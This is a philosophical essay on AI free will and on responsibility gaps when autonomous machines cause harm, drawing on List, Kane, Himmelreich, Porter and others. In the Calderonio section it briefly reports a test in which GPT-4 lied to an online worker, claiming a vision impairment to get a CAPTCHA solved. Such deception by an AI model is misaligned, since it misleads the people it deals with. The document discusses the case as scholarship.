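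According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics doubt that people try to make a particular choice, as opposed to trying to make up their minds. Trying to make two incompatible choices at once also seems irrational. The bigger problem is explaining the businesswoman's first free choice. The man is responsible for breaking the table because he was free when he swung his arm, so by the same standard the businesswoman's efforts to choose must already be free. Kane traces their freedom to her earlier free choices, which cannot explain the first one.

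A machine that met his conditions would need two conflicting goals, a process working towards each, and real chance events that enter through the conflict itself. Engineers could build something roughly like this. The delivery robot might have one network that favours punctuality and another that favours keeping clear of people, with circuits so sensitive that quantum events affect which one prevails. Adding a random number to the final score would not be enough, because that noise would come from outside the robot's goals, like the twitch that spoiled Austin's putt. The robot would also have to endorse the reasons for its choice, and the choice would have to shape what it wanted afterwards. Learning could produce that lasting change, but there is no agreed test for endorsement.

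### Settling what was open

According to a review in Philosophy Now, Helen Steward thinks that libertarians have focused too much on deciding and choosing. In *A Metaphysics for Freedom*, Steward (2012) argues that to act at all is to settle something, such as whether one's arm will go up. If determinism were true, everything would have been settled long ago and nobody could settle anything now, so there would be no actions and no agents, human or animal. An agent also keeps settling things throughout an action, because at each moment she could stop or change course. In The Philosophers' Magazine, Steward contrasts this two-way power with the one-way powers of ordinary things. Under the right conditions, copper sulphate must dissolve when put in water, but a person who is able to raise her arm is also able not to.

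Derk Pereboom's review of Mele's book *Aspects of Agency* gives a definition that makes this easier to apply. An agent settles which action occurs if she both determines and makes the difference as to which one occurs. The radioactive weapon doesn't meet this definition because the atom makes the difference.

The luck objection applies here too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Leo, who causes his own decision to tell the truth but, until he did so, might have caused a decision to lie. Nothing earlier explains why he did one rather than the other. Defenders answer that the difference lies in how Leo exercised his freedom, so it is not mere luck. The encyclopedia raises another worry about views on which objects, and not just events, are basic causes. On such a view, an electron might also settle what it does without anything determining it. A free agent may then differ from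 an electron because the agent acts for a purpose. If so, electrons and people can both have openness, and purpose separates a decision from a chance event. A compatibilist will ask why a system that has purposes also needs openness.

Steward would require the machine as a whole, not just one component, to have the power to refrain as well as to act. She bases freedom on what biological forms of organisation make possible, so a robot assembled from separately replaceable parts seems a poor candidate. *A Strong Compatibilist Account of Settling* disputes her starting point and defends a notion of settling that is compatible with determinism. If that notion is adequate, a machine could settle matters without any chance process inside it.

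### Whether a decision needs more than one open outcome

Premise 5 of the thesis is that a decision is real only if more than one outcome was objectively open. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), Harry Frankfurt argues against a closely related principle, that people are responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. In a standard version of Frankfurt's cases, a neuroscientist called Black wants Jones to shoot the mayor and has secretly put a device in Jones's brain. If Jones shows any sign of deciding not to shoot, the device will make him decide to do it. Jones decides to shoot for his own reasons, and the device never intervenes. He could not have avoided the decision, but he made it himself and seems fully responsible.

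Libertarians often reply with a dilemma about the sign that the device watches for. If the sign guarantees what Jones will decide, then something had already determined his decision, and a libertarian will not grant that he was responsible. If the sign does not guarantee his decision, Jones could still have decided, before the device reacted, not to shoot. He could at least have shown the sign, in which case the shooting would not have been his own doing. A defender of the thesis can use this to repair premise 5, so that the outcome may be certain as long as it is open whether the agent will bring it about by its own decision.

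Kane concedes more to Frankfurt. He accepts that people can be responsible for actions they could not have avoided, and even for actions their character determined, if they formed that character partly through earlier undetermined choices. Premise 5 is therefore too strict even for a leading libertarian. An assessor who replays the delivery robot's last minute and finds it determined has not ruled out undetermined events earlier in the robot's history. Randomness during training would not meet Kane's condition, though, because it shaped the robot's goals without the robot choosing anything.

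Mele has described a view on which the openness can lie within deliberation, where chance affects which considerations come to mind and the person's judgement may then determine the decision. A robot could technically meet this requirement if a quantum source picked which stored records it consulted and a fixed program then compared them. Many libertarians would object that, once the records were picked, nothing the robot did could have changed the result.

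### Choice above a deterministic program

Christian List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, agrees with libertarians that a free agent must have alternatives. He denies that this requires any indeterminism in physics or in computer code. On his account, a system has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

1. It is an intentional agent, which means that it acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
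2. It has alternative possibilities, which means that there are different courses of action it could take.
3. It has causal control, which means that its beliefs, desires or similar states are the difference-making causes of its actions.

List counts a state as a belief if it represents how things are, and as a desire if it represents or ranks how things should be. He follows Levinstein and Herrmann in holding that whether AI systems have such states is largely an empirical matter. They argue that a model trained only to predict text might still develop beliefs, because representing the world accurately helps prediction. List also cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found units inside language models that reliably encode locations and dates. When beliefs and goals successfully explain a system's behaviour, he treats this as evidence that the system is an agent, but not as what makes it one, much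 as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive.

He bases his case for alternatives on how such explanations work. A political scientist who explains a vote assumes that the voter had several parties to choose from, judged them against her goals, and picked one on that basis. Without those options, the explanation makes no sense. So if the best way to explain an AI system is to treat it as an agent, we already attribute options to it when we explain it that way.

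For causal control, two counterfactual statements must be true of a mental state M and an action A:

1. If the agent were not in M, it would not do A.
2. If the agent were in M in other similar circumstances, it would do A.

For the delivery robot, let M be its stored estimate that the road is quicker than the pavement. Both statements are then plausible, because the robot would have stayed on the pavement without that estimate and would have taken the road on a similar street with it. The exact electrical state of its circuits that evening does not satisfy the first statement, because the robot would still have taken the road if one voltage had been slightly different. The radioactive weapon fails the second statement whatever internal state one chooses for M, because the atom might not decay in similar circumstances. List's third condition therefore separates a decision from a chance event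 whether or not anything was objectively open.

### Possibility at the level of the agent

List argues that an agent running a deterministic program can still have alternatives, because what is possible depends on the level of description. For example, an invented robot believes the road is slightly quicker than the pavement, wants to be on time and wants to avoid people. Three detailed physical states, m₁, m₂ and m₃, would each put the robot in this psychological state, S. The program takes m₁ and m₂ to the road and m₃ to the pavement. Both actions are therefore possible given S, although only one is possible given any particular physical state. In general, an action is possible at the level of the agent if at least one physical state that realises the agent's psychological state leads to it.

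Someone who knew the program and that the robot was in m₃ could predict that it would stay on the pavement, so this is not objective uncertainty by the definition used so far. List's reasoning would also make a coin toss open in a deterministic world, since a rough description of the toss fits some physical states that lead to heads and others that lead to tails. A critic may conclude that List has renamed ordinary ignorance of the details.

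The reply is that agent-level possibility does not depend on what anyone knows. Which actions are compatible with S is a fact about the robot, and that fact does not change when an engineer learns that the robot is in m₃. The philosophers who defend chance in deterministic worlds make a similar claim about the probabilities of statistical mechanics. A rough description of a coin may also leave several outcomes possible, but List would not say that the coin chooses, because it has no psychological state.

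Both sides have a point, because "objective" can mean either independent of anyone's beliefs or, more strictly, impossible to remove even with full knowledge of the world and its laws. Agent-level openness is objective only in the first sense, but the thesis requires the second, because under the thesis any uncertainty that full knowledge would remove is mere ignorance.

If a defender of the thesis nevertheless accepts agent-level openness, premise 5 becomes redundant, because every system that makes real decisions would count as open. The thesis would no longer depend on which theory of quantum mechanics is true, and an ordinary computer could in principle cause a responsibility gap. If the defender rejects agent-level openness, then on List's account the robot makes real decisions although its behaviour is fixed, and premise 5 is false. So anyone who accepts List's account of choice has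 to give up the idea that a gap requires physical openness. Many philosophers will be willing to give it up. List cites a survey in which almost 60% of professional philosophers described themselves as compatibilists.

Unlike Frankfurt, List thinks a free choice requires alternatives. Martin Luther supposedly said of his criticism of the Church that he could do no other, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett took this as an example of a free choice without alternatives. List thinks Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning values he was not prepared to give up.

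### Why being unpredictable is not a sign of choice

List also rejects the idea that a free system must be unpredictable. His friends know that he dislikes alcohol and can predict what he will order in a restaurant, but he still chooses. A choice can be predictable because the agent has reasons that other people understand. In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, John Hooker (2018) agrees that a machine can act even if someone who knows its program can predict everything it will do. This matters for Matthias's argument that people are not responsible for what learning machines do because they cannot predict it. The robot's detour surprised everyone, but that is no evidence that the robot chose it.

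Some machines can be explained by their goals, but a description of the mechanism explains them at least as well. One can say, for example, that a thermostat wants the room to be warmer, or that a chess program prefers one move to another. List would attribute free will to a system only if treating it as a choosing agent explains its behaviour clearly better than not doing so. The delivery robot probably fails this test, because its rule of saving time is enough to explain the detour. The case for free will is stronger for a system built on a large language model, which can handle instructions and situations that nobody listed in advance.

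List's way of applying the test still poses a difficulty because it depends on the explainer's tools. He suggests that a system may qualify if it is so complex that explaining it without reference to beliefs and goals is practically infeasible. But if engineers learned to trace every step in a model's calculations, the model would not lose any ability to choose as a result. List can fairly reply that explanation is only evidence of agency, and that evidence can change while the facts stay the same. Even so, an assessor's verdict may depend on the methods available to her.

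### The view that machines only execute

In *The Start Button Problem*, Vincenzo Calderonio (2025) denies that AI systems act at all. He starts from a test in which GPT-4, with some prompting from researchers, hired a worker online to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep automated programs out of websites. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. No one had told it to lie, and Calderonio asks whether the lie was the machine's action.

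Calderonio imagines a car factory that runs without people, except that a human must press a start button before each production cycle. In the first scenario, everything goes to plan, and he holds the person who pressed the button responsible for the car. In the second, a part is missing, and the robots make a substitute from other parts and change the car's design. The operator neither foresaw nor controlled this. Calderonio still denies that the robots decided to adapt, because they were executing a program that gave them the ability to adapt from the beginning. Unlike a person, who can stay in bed when the alarm clock rings, the factory has to start when the button is pressed, and after that it can only finish or fail.

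He considers adding a clause that makes the program disregard instructions at random, and answers that this would only carry out the programmer's will. He is right that random disobedience is no more a decision than the radioactive weapon's shot. But he goes too far when he treats a machine that deliberately refuses an unethical order as merely executing its code. By that reasoning, a person who refuses one might merely be acting out her genes and upbringing.

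The fact that a person must press the start button is also weak evidence about whether a system makes decisions afterwards. A patient under a general anaesthetic cannot do anything until the doctors let her wake, but nobody concludes that her later choices are theirs. List makes a similar point about systems that act only when prompted, comparing them to hibernating animals whose agency is dormant. He imagines a drone that patrols a coastline for a long period and responds to threats nobody defined in advance. Someone started the drone, but that does not settle whether it decides anything during the patrol. Calderonio also stipulates that the factory cannot stop, but designers could build one that halts when a part is missing. His argument does show that a person made a choice at the start, but he says only that it may narrow the responsibility gap, not close it entirely.

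Joseph Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, gives a better argument for a similar conclusion about language models. On his account, responsibility does not require indeterminism, but a responsible agent must have thoughts that mean something to the agent itself and must be able to treat its actions as its own commitments. A thermometer's reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and Keshet thinks the same is true of what a language model's words are about. Sampling makes the output vary randomly, but in his view it does not make the model the author of that output. He applies the same argument to reasoning models, which may generate several candidate answers and select the most frequent one without recognising any of them as supported by reasons.

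Keshet's point about sampling is sound and fits everything List says. His claim that models do not respond to reasons is less secure. He bases it partly on their learning to predict the next word of human text, and says that sampling plays no part in training. For many current models, that describes only the first stage of training. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own answers and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. This does not show that a model has commitments, but it makes the training method weaker evidence that it has none. Keshet also says that a model may defend keeping promises in one conversation and breaking them in another, without any capacity to reconcile the two. Researchers can test whether a given system has that capacity.

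### Whether current agents already qualify

The Finnish philosopher and psychology researcher Frank Martela argued in 2025 that some AI agents already have free will. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* describes his study, which applies ideas from Dennett and List to two agents built on language models. One is Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft. The other is a fictional killer drone called "Spitenik", with the cognitive abilities of today's unmanned aircraft. Martela concludes that both have goals, make genuine choices and control their actions. He told ZME Science that anything meeting these conditions must count as having free will, and he thinks an agent can have alternatives even if its choices are caused. He calls this "functional free will". According to The Debrief, he thinks we need to assume that the latest agents have free will to understand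 them and predict their behaviour. The Debrief also reports that he thinks his approach applies broadly to other generative systems, although he examined only these two agents.

List finds this broadly consistent with his own view but does not himself claim that current systems have free will. He dislikes Martela's contrast between functional and physical free will because it suggests that the functional kind is inferior. He thinks free will exists only at the level of agents, so there is no physical kind to compare it with. Keshet's reply to Dennett also applies to Martela. Treating a system as if it had beliefs may help people predict it without showing that the beliefs mean anything to the system.

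Voyager carries more weight as an example than Spitenik, which is fictional. The story can show that a drone with Spitenik's abilities would meet the conditions, but not that any drone does. Voyager is a real system that sets itself tasks in the game, writes programs to carry them out and keeps the programs that work. It is hard to explain in detail what it does next without mentioning those tasks, which on List's account is good evidence of choice. This would not satisfy Kane or Steward, because Voyager could do all of it on a deterministic computer.

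### Signs of a decision

Until philosophers agree, an assessor can look for signs of a decision that most of them would take seriously. One is that the system's behaviour changes when its reasons change. In *Moral Agency in Silico*, Morgan Porter (2024) gave language models moral dilemmas at temperature zero, to remove deliberate randomness. Porter then added facts, such as a personal relationship or social pressure, to see whether the models would revise their judgements. The assessor could replay an accident in the same way, changing one relevant fact at a time. But a thermostat also responds to relevant facts, so the range of facts a system responds to matters more than a single success. And a model that changes its answer under social pressure may have given way without weighing any reason, as people sometimes do.

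List's two counterfactuals suggest a more exact test. The assessor removes the goal or belief that supposedly explains the behaviour, restores it in slightly different circumstances, and checks whether the behaviour disappears and returns. If the behaviour varies with the random seed while the goal stays the same, the goal does not explain the part that varies. This test can mislead in both directions. A chess program passes it easily, and a system that does decide may seem to fail if the assessor has misidentified its goal.

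The assessor can also ask the machine why it acted as it did. Hooker imagines a housework robot that leaves the dishes unwashed and explains that its joints are starting to rust, so its mechanic has advised it to avoid water until it gets a rustproof coating. If its owner can routinely get such coherent reasons, he thinks, she can rationally regard it as an agent. But language models are trained on human explanations and can produce a fluent reason for almost anything, including behaviour that had a different cause. The assessor should therefore test the stated reason by checking whether the robot washes the dishes once it has its coating. A machine that gives no explanation may still have had reasons that it has no means of reporting.

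A written record of the system comparing options is useful for the same purpose but needs the same check, since the system may have chosen its action in some other way. If changing the record partway through changes what the system does, the comparison was probably part of the cause. Even then, as Keshet observes, the system may make its final selection just by counting which answer came up most often.

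Steward's work suggests looking at what happened after the action began, because an agent can break off or change course. The assessor might show the delivery robot a pedestrian when the robot is already halfway along the vans. If it stops, that may be an emergency brake that works the same way whatever the robot's goals are. If it slows down only when a collision is likely, and does so even if that makes the delivery late, it is at least balancing two aims. A short formula with a penalty for collisions could produce that behaviour too, and if the formula explains everything the robot does, List would class the robot with the chess program.

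## Whether a machine's decision relieves the people behind it

Suppose the delivery robot did decide to take the road, on whichever account of deciding is correct. The grocery chain can then say that the robot chose the manoeuvre that broke the woman's ankle, which is a different excuse from ignorance. People accept this kind of excuse when the chooser is a human adult. For example, a shop that sells a kitchen knife to an ordinary customer is not to blame if he stabs his neighbour with it. Statement 7 of the thesis extends the excuse to machines, including machines that are not themselves fit for blame.

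### Free acts that break the link

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the classic account of this excuse in *Causation in the Law*. They held that a second person's "free, deliberate, and informed intervention" normally relieves the first person of criminal responsibility, if the second means to exploit the situation and the two are not acting together. Lawyers call such an intervention a *novus actus interveniens*, a new intervening act. As Lipton (1992) explains in *Causation Outside the Law*, Hart and Honoré thought courts rely on distinctions people already draw in ordinary causal judgments. In *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, Summers argues that psychological experiments support their principle about choice, so the rule is probably relevant to morality as well as law.

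*Causing trouble* (2007) discusses an English case that shows how far the rule can reach. Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to another resident of his hostel, who injected himself and died. The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, ruled that Kennedy had not caused the death, because the other man knowingly chose to inject himself. The Lords also overruled an earlier decision against someone who had held a belt round a drug user's arm during the injection.

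But the judgment also lists exceptions, including the young and anyone who for some reason is not fully responsible. The legal scholar Glanville Williams, on whom the Lords relied, explains why these matter. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021) quotes him as writing that the later actor "replaces" the first person "as the responsible actor", and he requires the later actor to be of responsible years and sound mind. On this explanation, the first person is relieved of responsibility because someone else takes it on. A machine that is not fit for blame cannot replace anyone in this way, which is a serious problem for statement 7.

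A defender of the thesis could reply that the link between a person and a harm sometimes breaks even when nobody else takes over the blame. The encyclopedia entry "Causation in the Law" gives the example of a stabbing victim who would have survived, but who drowns when a bridge collapses under the ambulance. Courts would probably not hold the attacker responsible for the drowning, because the collapse was so extraordinary. If the robot's choice breaks the link for the same reason, it does not matter that it was a choice, since an equally unlikely burst tyre would also break the link.

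A responsible adult's free act does not always break the causal link between what someone else did earlier and the resulting harm. *Novus Actus and Beyond* describes a woman called Wallace who poured acid over a former lover while he slept. When doctors ruled out any improvement, he asked for euthanasia in Belgium and lawfully received it. His decision was considered and informed, yet the Court of Appeal let the murder charge go to the jury, which convicted Wallace only of causing grievous bodily harm with intent. The article argues that she did cause his death. It follows the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who thought that the more expectable someone's behaviour is, the less likely it is to break the link between an earlier contributor and the harm, whether or not the behaviour is voluntary. If Feinberg is right, whether anyone could have expected a robot's behaviour matters more than whether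 the robot decided on it.

### Parents, employers, commanders and people who incite

In several familiar relationships, one person answers for what another chooses to do, and these relationships fit the grocery chain's situation to different degrees.

Incitement is a poor model for people's responsibility for a machine's decision. Williams explains that lawyers developed separate rules for accomplices because a free choice normally breaks the causal link. An accomplice's guilt derives from the guilt of the person who commits the crime. Kennedy could not be an accomplice, because the man who injected himself had done nothing unlawful. Similarly, someone who urges on a machine that is incapable of wrongdoing has no wrongdoer to assist. The model would fit if the machine itself could be blamed, but then there would be no responsibility gap.

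Employers pay for wrongs that their employees commit at work, even if the employers contributed nothing to them. *Causation in the Law* describes this as bearing the risk of someone else's conduct, and notes that courts sometimes treat the owners of animals and machines the same way. Treating the grocery chain this way would make it liable without proof that it deserved blame.

Parents are a closer comparison. Sparrow compared a weapon's designers to parents whose children have left home, but the grocery chain sends its robot out every day and can keep it in the depot whenever it likes, which seems more like looking after a small child. *Causation in the Law* has a similar example, in which a government department takes young offenders to the seaside and they vandalise some yachts. A court would probably hold the department directly responsible in a civil case, because the offenders are young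 and the damage is predictable.

Commanders have authority over their soldiers, and their role requires them to answer for what the soldiers do. But a soldier is usually a responsible adult who can share the blame, and a machine may not be. If someone uses a person who can't be held responsible to commit a crime, criminal courts treat him as having committed it himself. They would treat the department this way if it had drugged the offenders to make them aggressive, or tricked them into thinking they were supposed to wreck the yachts. They would also treat someone who set a spring-gun this way, even if only one of the gun's six chambers was loaded. But people who do these things usually intend harm, and the grocery chain did not. The seaside trip is therefore the best match for the chain's case. The department's blame for the damage on that trip depends on what it should have expected and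 how well it supervised the offenders.

### Robillard's dilemma

Michael Robillard thinks that responsibility gaps seem possible only because people imagine a machine that makes decisions without being responsible for them. Robillard (2025), in *Does Terminator Have Rights?*, restates his argument about autonomous weapons in six steps:

1. An autonomous weapon either is an actual autonomous agent and decision-maker or it is not.
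2. If it is, it bears the responsibility for its own targeting decisions.
3. It would then also have rights, or at least interests that deserve moral concern.
4. If it is not, responsibility falls on the people who design, implement and use it, as with other harms that many people produce together.
5. These two options cover every place where responsibility could lie.
6. So there is no responsibility gap.

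He had described both branches more fully in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons Is Getting Wrong*. If the weapon is an agent, its responsibility grows in proportion to its autonomy, and people might seriously wrong it by switching it off, reprogramming it or making it fight their wars. If it is not an agent, people are responsible to the extent that they knew or should have known what they were contributing to and could have acted otherwise. If nobody could have foreseen the harm, it was an accident, like an unforeseeable malfunction in any other weapon. The 2025 version also allows for accidents, so step 4 cannot mean that someone is always to blame. Robillard expects the second branch to apply to every machine, because he does not believe that any program will ever be conscious.

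On the second branch, Robillard agrees with the thesis that the harm was either somebody's fault or an accident. They disagree about a machine that really decides. Robillard holds that the machine then bears any responsibility the people no longer bear. Sparrow, in a passage quoted in Danaher's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (2017), allows that it may fall on neither the people nor the machine.

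Step 1 is logically true, so the argument depends on what Robillard means by an agent. The earlier article describes a moral agent as something that can guide itself by moral and other reasons, bear responsibility, and have rights or interests. On this definition, step 2 is trivially true. But a machine that makes decisions and cannot bear responsibility then falls under step 4, and Robillard still has to show that its decisions do not relieve the people behind it. If "agent" means anything that makes real decisions, step 4 is easier to accept but step 2 becomes doubtful. Robillard's *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017) calls it incoherent to suppose that a weapon makes genuine decisions without being morally responsible for them. Elsewhere he mocks the idea as a "weird moral chimera". This is more a statement of his position than an argument for it, and there seem to be counterexamples.

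### Agents that decide but are not fit for blame

An agent can make a decision without being fully to blame for it. A four-year-old who throws a toy at her brother because he took her biscuit has made a decision, but nobody blames her as they would an adult. Dogs and chimpanzees arguably make decisions too. List holds that free will is necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility, so on his account a machine could choose freely and still lack something that blame requires, such as an understanding of right and wrong.

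Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, calls such things "merely minimal agents". They form beliefs, decide and act, but cannot be responsible for what they do. He suggests that some groups of people belong here as well as computer programs and autonomous weapons, and he defines an important kind of responsibility gap in terms of them:

1. A merely minimal agent does something.
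2. No one is responsible for it.
3. If a human person had done it, that person would be responsible.

The first condition excludes floods and landslides. Himmelreich admits in a footnote that the definition still seems too broad, because it counts harm done by an animal as a gap when nobody is responsible. If a dog slips a sound lead and bites a jogger, few people would be troubled that nobody is responsible. He thinks this raises the question of whether, and why, responsibility gaps are a problem, and he assumes only for the sake of argument that they are.

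Himmelreich also uses "decide" in a thin sense, in which a driverless car decides to stop when a light is about to turn red. Minimal agents of this kind are already common, but their decisions hardly seem enough to relieve anyone of responsibility, so the thesis needs more substantial decisions. Children make substantial decisions without being fit for blame, so Robillard is wrong to call this combination incoherent.

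Whether such an agent's decision relieves anyone of blame is a separate question, and examples involving children count against the thesis that it does. If a militia leader gives a nine-year-old a rifle and posts him at a checkpoint, and the boy shoots a traveller out of boredom, the boy's choice hardly reduces the leader's blame for the death. A critic can fairly object that giving the boy a rifle was already wrong. That objection doesn't apply to a careful father who leaves the room for a moment, and whose four-year-old daughter throws a toy out of the window and injures a passer-by. If he had no reason to expect this, neither of them is to blame. But he would be just as blameless if the wind had blown the toy off the sill and he had had no more reason to expect that. He is excused because he took care and could not have known, and his daughter's decision adds nothing to that excuse.

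The same comparison works for machines. Of the two hypothetical robots discussed earlier, robot B failed because of a quantum event to which its operator gave a credence of 0.0003. A third hypothetical robot, C, makes real decisions but is not fit for blame. Its operator has a credence of 0.0003 that C will choose to do something that injures a person on its next trip. Her evidence is as good as that of B's operator, and she can take the same precautions. If C were a human courier, she might say that she was entitled to leave his conduct to him, since he understood the rules and could answer for breaking them. She cannot say that about C, so it is hard to see why she should deserve less blame than B's operator.

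Feinberg saw nothing mysterious in causing another person's voluntary act, and he thought such an act could belong to both people. On that view, an injury that C chose to cause could also be the operator's doing. *Novus Actus and Beyond* traces the opposing view to philosophers who hold that an act governed by one person's will cannot also be another person's doing. But even if the injury was C's doing alone, the operator still sent C out with a known risk. Statement 7 therefore looks false for machines that are not fit for blame.

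### Control over a risk

Himmelreich reaches a similar result by asking what a commander controls. He offers a demanding definition, on which she has control over whether an outcome occurs if there is an order she can give such that:

1. if she gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations; and
2. if she did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

A commander who orders a reliable weapon to bomb a particular compound controls the bombing in this sense. Suppose instead that she orders it to patrol a large region, out of contact, and attack legitimate targets. She does not control whether it bombs a given target, because in similar situations it might bomb another or none. But Himmelreich argues that she does control a "probabilistic outcome", in which the weapon is deployed and bombs some target or none, so she controls whether people face the risk.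 He compares her to a killer who starts a machine that will kill one of two captives at random. The killer does not control which captive dies but is still responsible.

The main objection is that the commander seems responsible for bombing these particular people, not just for a risk. But she cannot be if responsibility requires control and she did not control that bombing. Himmelreich accepts that she is not strictly responsible for the particular bombing. He thinks our intuition is clear about whether she has to answer for something, but much less clear about exactly what. We can truly say that the killer is responsible for the first captive's death, even if this is true because he controlled whether one of the two captives died.

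That reply works well for the killer, who meant someone to die. For commanders with good intentions, Himmelreich uses the example of a mountain rescue in which the climber and one of the rescuers die. The person who ordered the attempt has to justify the risk and perhaps apologise, but may not deserve blame. Himmelreich says explicitly that he is arguing for this kind of answerability, and that blame depends on further facts, such as whether the commander was negligent. His argument therefore removes one reason to think nobody is to blame, the supposed lack of control, but it doesn't show that somebody is.

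Control over a risk is also not always enough to make someone the cause of a death when another person's act intervenes. Kennedy controlled a risk, since the other man could not have injected himself with that syringe if Kennedy had not handed it over, yet the Lords ruled that Kennedy did not cause the death. The commander's case differs because her weapon is not a responsible adult. Given that difference, it matters little whether the weapon mistook surrendering soldiers for fighters or deliberately set out to kill them. Himmelreich thinks the commander accepted both risks when she deployed it.

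### Responsibility traced through delegation

In *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, Zoë Porter (2021) starts from the fact that people can be responsible for what they do while they lack control. A drunk driver who hits a child may barely know what he is doing, but we trace his responsibility back to his earlier choice to drink and drive. Porter argues that responsibility also traces back to people who delegate a task to a machine, because they start the task and the machine carries it out in their place and with their authority. Starting something would not be enough by itself, because someone who organises a cricket match is not responsible if the ball knocks a fielder unconscious.

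In Porter's main example, Jacinta is riding in a self-driving car, which takes a detour to avoid traffic. A child runs out from behind parked cars, and the striped shadows of the trees delay the sensors. The car asks Jacinta to take over, but she has too little time, and it hits the child. Porter finds three levels of delegation. Jacinta handed over the driving, regulators approved the car for those roads, and engineers set the limits within which it operates. Porter argues that the injury is attributable to all of them as if they had caused it personally, even though none of them foresaw it, so they are open to moral appraisal and have to justify their decisions. This holds whether or not the car really decided anything, since a system could do a decision-maker's job "entirely mindlessly".

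On Porter's view, delegators who must answer for a harm are to blame for it only if they were negligent, if they ignored moral questions such as who bears the risk and who benefits, or if their purpose did not justify the risk. This is much stricter than a ban on carelessness. Delivering vital supplies to a remote area might justify the risk, but Porter asks whether Jacinta's convenience and her delight in new technology could. If the delegators meet all three standards, nobody is to blame, but they still have to answer for the harm, so Porter concludes that "gaps in blame do not entail gaps in responsibility".

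The comparison with the drunk driver gives only limited support for blaming Jacinta. His earlier choice was already wrong, so blame can be traced back to it, whereas Jacinta used an approved car as its makers intended. Tracing the injury back to her choice connects her to it but does not make that choice any worse. The strict standard of purpose is also hard to apply consistently. People who drive themselves to the supermarket also risk other people's lives for convenience, and if the self-driving car is safer, it would be odd to blame Jacinta for choosing it. Porter replies in effect that the machine's risk is special, because people who delegate give up direct control and the machine may behave in ways that no human driver would. That is a good reason to demand more testing, but it does not clearly make the safer choice more blameworthy.

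### Accepting blame in advance

If neither control nor delegation guarantees that someone is to blame, perhaps a person can agree in advance to take the blame. In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2013) grant Sparrow that programmers are not at fault for a truly autonomous robot's actions and that punishing an unfeeling robot is pointless. They propose that a president or general sign a "blank check", accepting blame for whatever the robots do as a condition of holding office. They admit that this resembles scapegoating, since the signer's only connection to the act may be the agreement, but they argue that the signer, unlike a scapegoat, consents. They compare the signer to a ship's captain, who accepts blame for her officers' conduct as part of the job. They add that nobody should deploy the robots unless someone is willing to sign.

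Holding a particular person responsible has real advantages for an army. Someone who expects punishment will probably insist on better tests, and victims will know whom to confront. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) argues that any accountability gap from military AI results from deliberate or negligent institutional choices and not from the technology. The practice fits that argument, because an institution can choose who will have to explain, resign or pay compensation.

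It is much less clear that consent can make someone blameworthy. A person who guarantees a friend's loan may have to repay it if the friend defaults, but she has not defaulted herself. Champagne and Tonkens consider the objection that their proposal is good policy but not a genuine moral link. They reply that the objection wrongly assumes that responsibility requires causing the act or some similar connection. But even without that assumption, one can doubt that a signature creates guilt. Suppose two generals deploy identical robots after equally careful tests and for equally good reasons, but only one has signed. If both robots kill civilians, the signer has duties that the other general lacks, and perhaps a penalty to face, but she did not show the civilians any less regard.

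They suggest that the signer should also receive the credit for a robot's admirable acts, even if she had almost nothing to do with them, and concede that this is less intuitive. If a robot rescued a family on its own initiative, the general who signed the form would not deserve a medal. For the same reason, she does not seem to deserve blame for a massacre just because she signed. She might well deserve blame if she signed without reading the test reports, but so would a general who deployed the robots without reading them and signed nothing.

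## Judging people who deploy a machine they cannot predict

People who deploy a learning machine don't know what it will do, and their ignorance may be innocent or careless. If it is careless, they can be at fault in the same way as a general who never reads the test reports. To judge them, an assessor has to ask what they believed about the danger, what they could have found out, and what they did about it.

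### Malice, recklessness and negligence

Someone acts with malice if she deploys a machine because she wants it to hurt people. She is reckless if she knows it may hurt people and deploys it anyway without a good enough reason. She is negligent if she fails to take reasonable care over a risk, even if she never thought of the risk. If a manager at the grocery chain saw a video of the robot driving along the road and kept sending it out because it was fast, she was reckless. A manager who never watched any of the videos was negligent if a reasonable person in her job would have watched some.

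Königs tests the idea of a responsibility gap with an invented case called Negligent Engineer. An engineer builds a highly autonomous vehicle that she can neither control nor precisely predict once she dispatches it. She makes no effort to anticipate or reduce the risks, and the vehicle injures bystanders. Königs stipulates that she designed, programmed and operated it alone, so that nobody else could share the blame. He thinks we would hold her responsible because she should have done more to foresee and limit the harm. The vehicle's unpredictability, if anything, gave her more reason to be careful, so it does not excuse her.

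He draws a "plausibility constraint" from this case: responsibility gaps can arise only where the harm was due to neither carelessness nor malice. He expects even Sparrow to accept it, since Sparrow would hardly excuse a commander who gave no thought to the civilians her weapon might kill.

The constraint creates a dilemma for people who believe in gaps. If they reject it, they have to say that a machine's autonomy excuses even careless and malicious people, and Königs knows of no promising defence of that view. If they accept it, they need to describe conduct that is blameless when an autonomous machine causes the harm but would have been blameworthy if a conventional machine had caused it. Königs thinks nobody has done this, though he does not conclude that gaps never arise.

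A believer in the responsibility gap might answer that Königs should compare the robot with a human, as Himmelreich does. If a courier had ridden along the road and hit the woman, the courier might be to blame, whereas the robot can't be. Königs objects that this depends on which courier we imagine, because a careful but unlucky one would be blameless too. The comparison also has a more basic problem, which is that replacing a careless courier with a robot removes someone who could have been blamed but doesn't excuse anyone else. If the chain took proper care over its courier, it would be blameless for the courier's accident too.

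### Whether negligence deserves blame

Some philosophers doubt that negligent people deserve blame at all. A reckless person knows about the danger and goes ahead anyway, but a negligent person may just have failed to think of it. Königs notes that Danaher, unlike others in this debate, insists that negligence alone is not enough for retributive blame.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes a more general argument, which Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen have defended. It can be applied to a manager who did not know that the robot was using the road.

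1. Her ignorance excuses her unless she is to blame for being ignorant.
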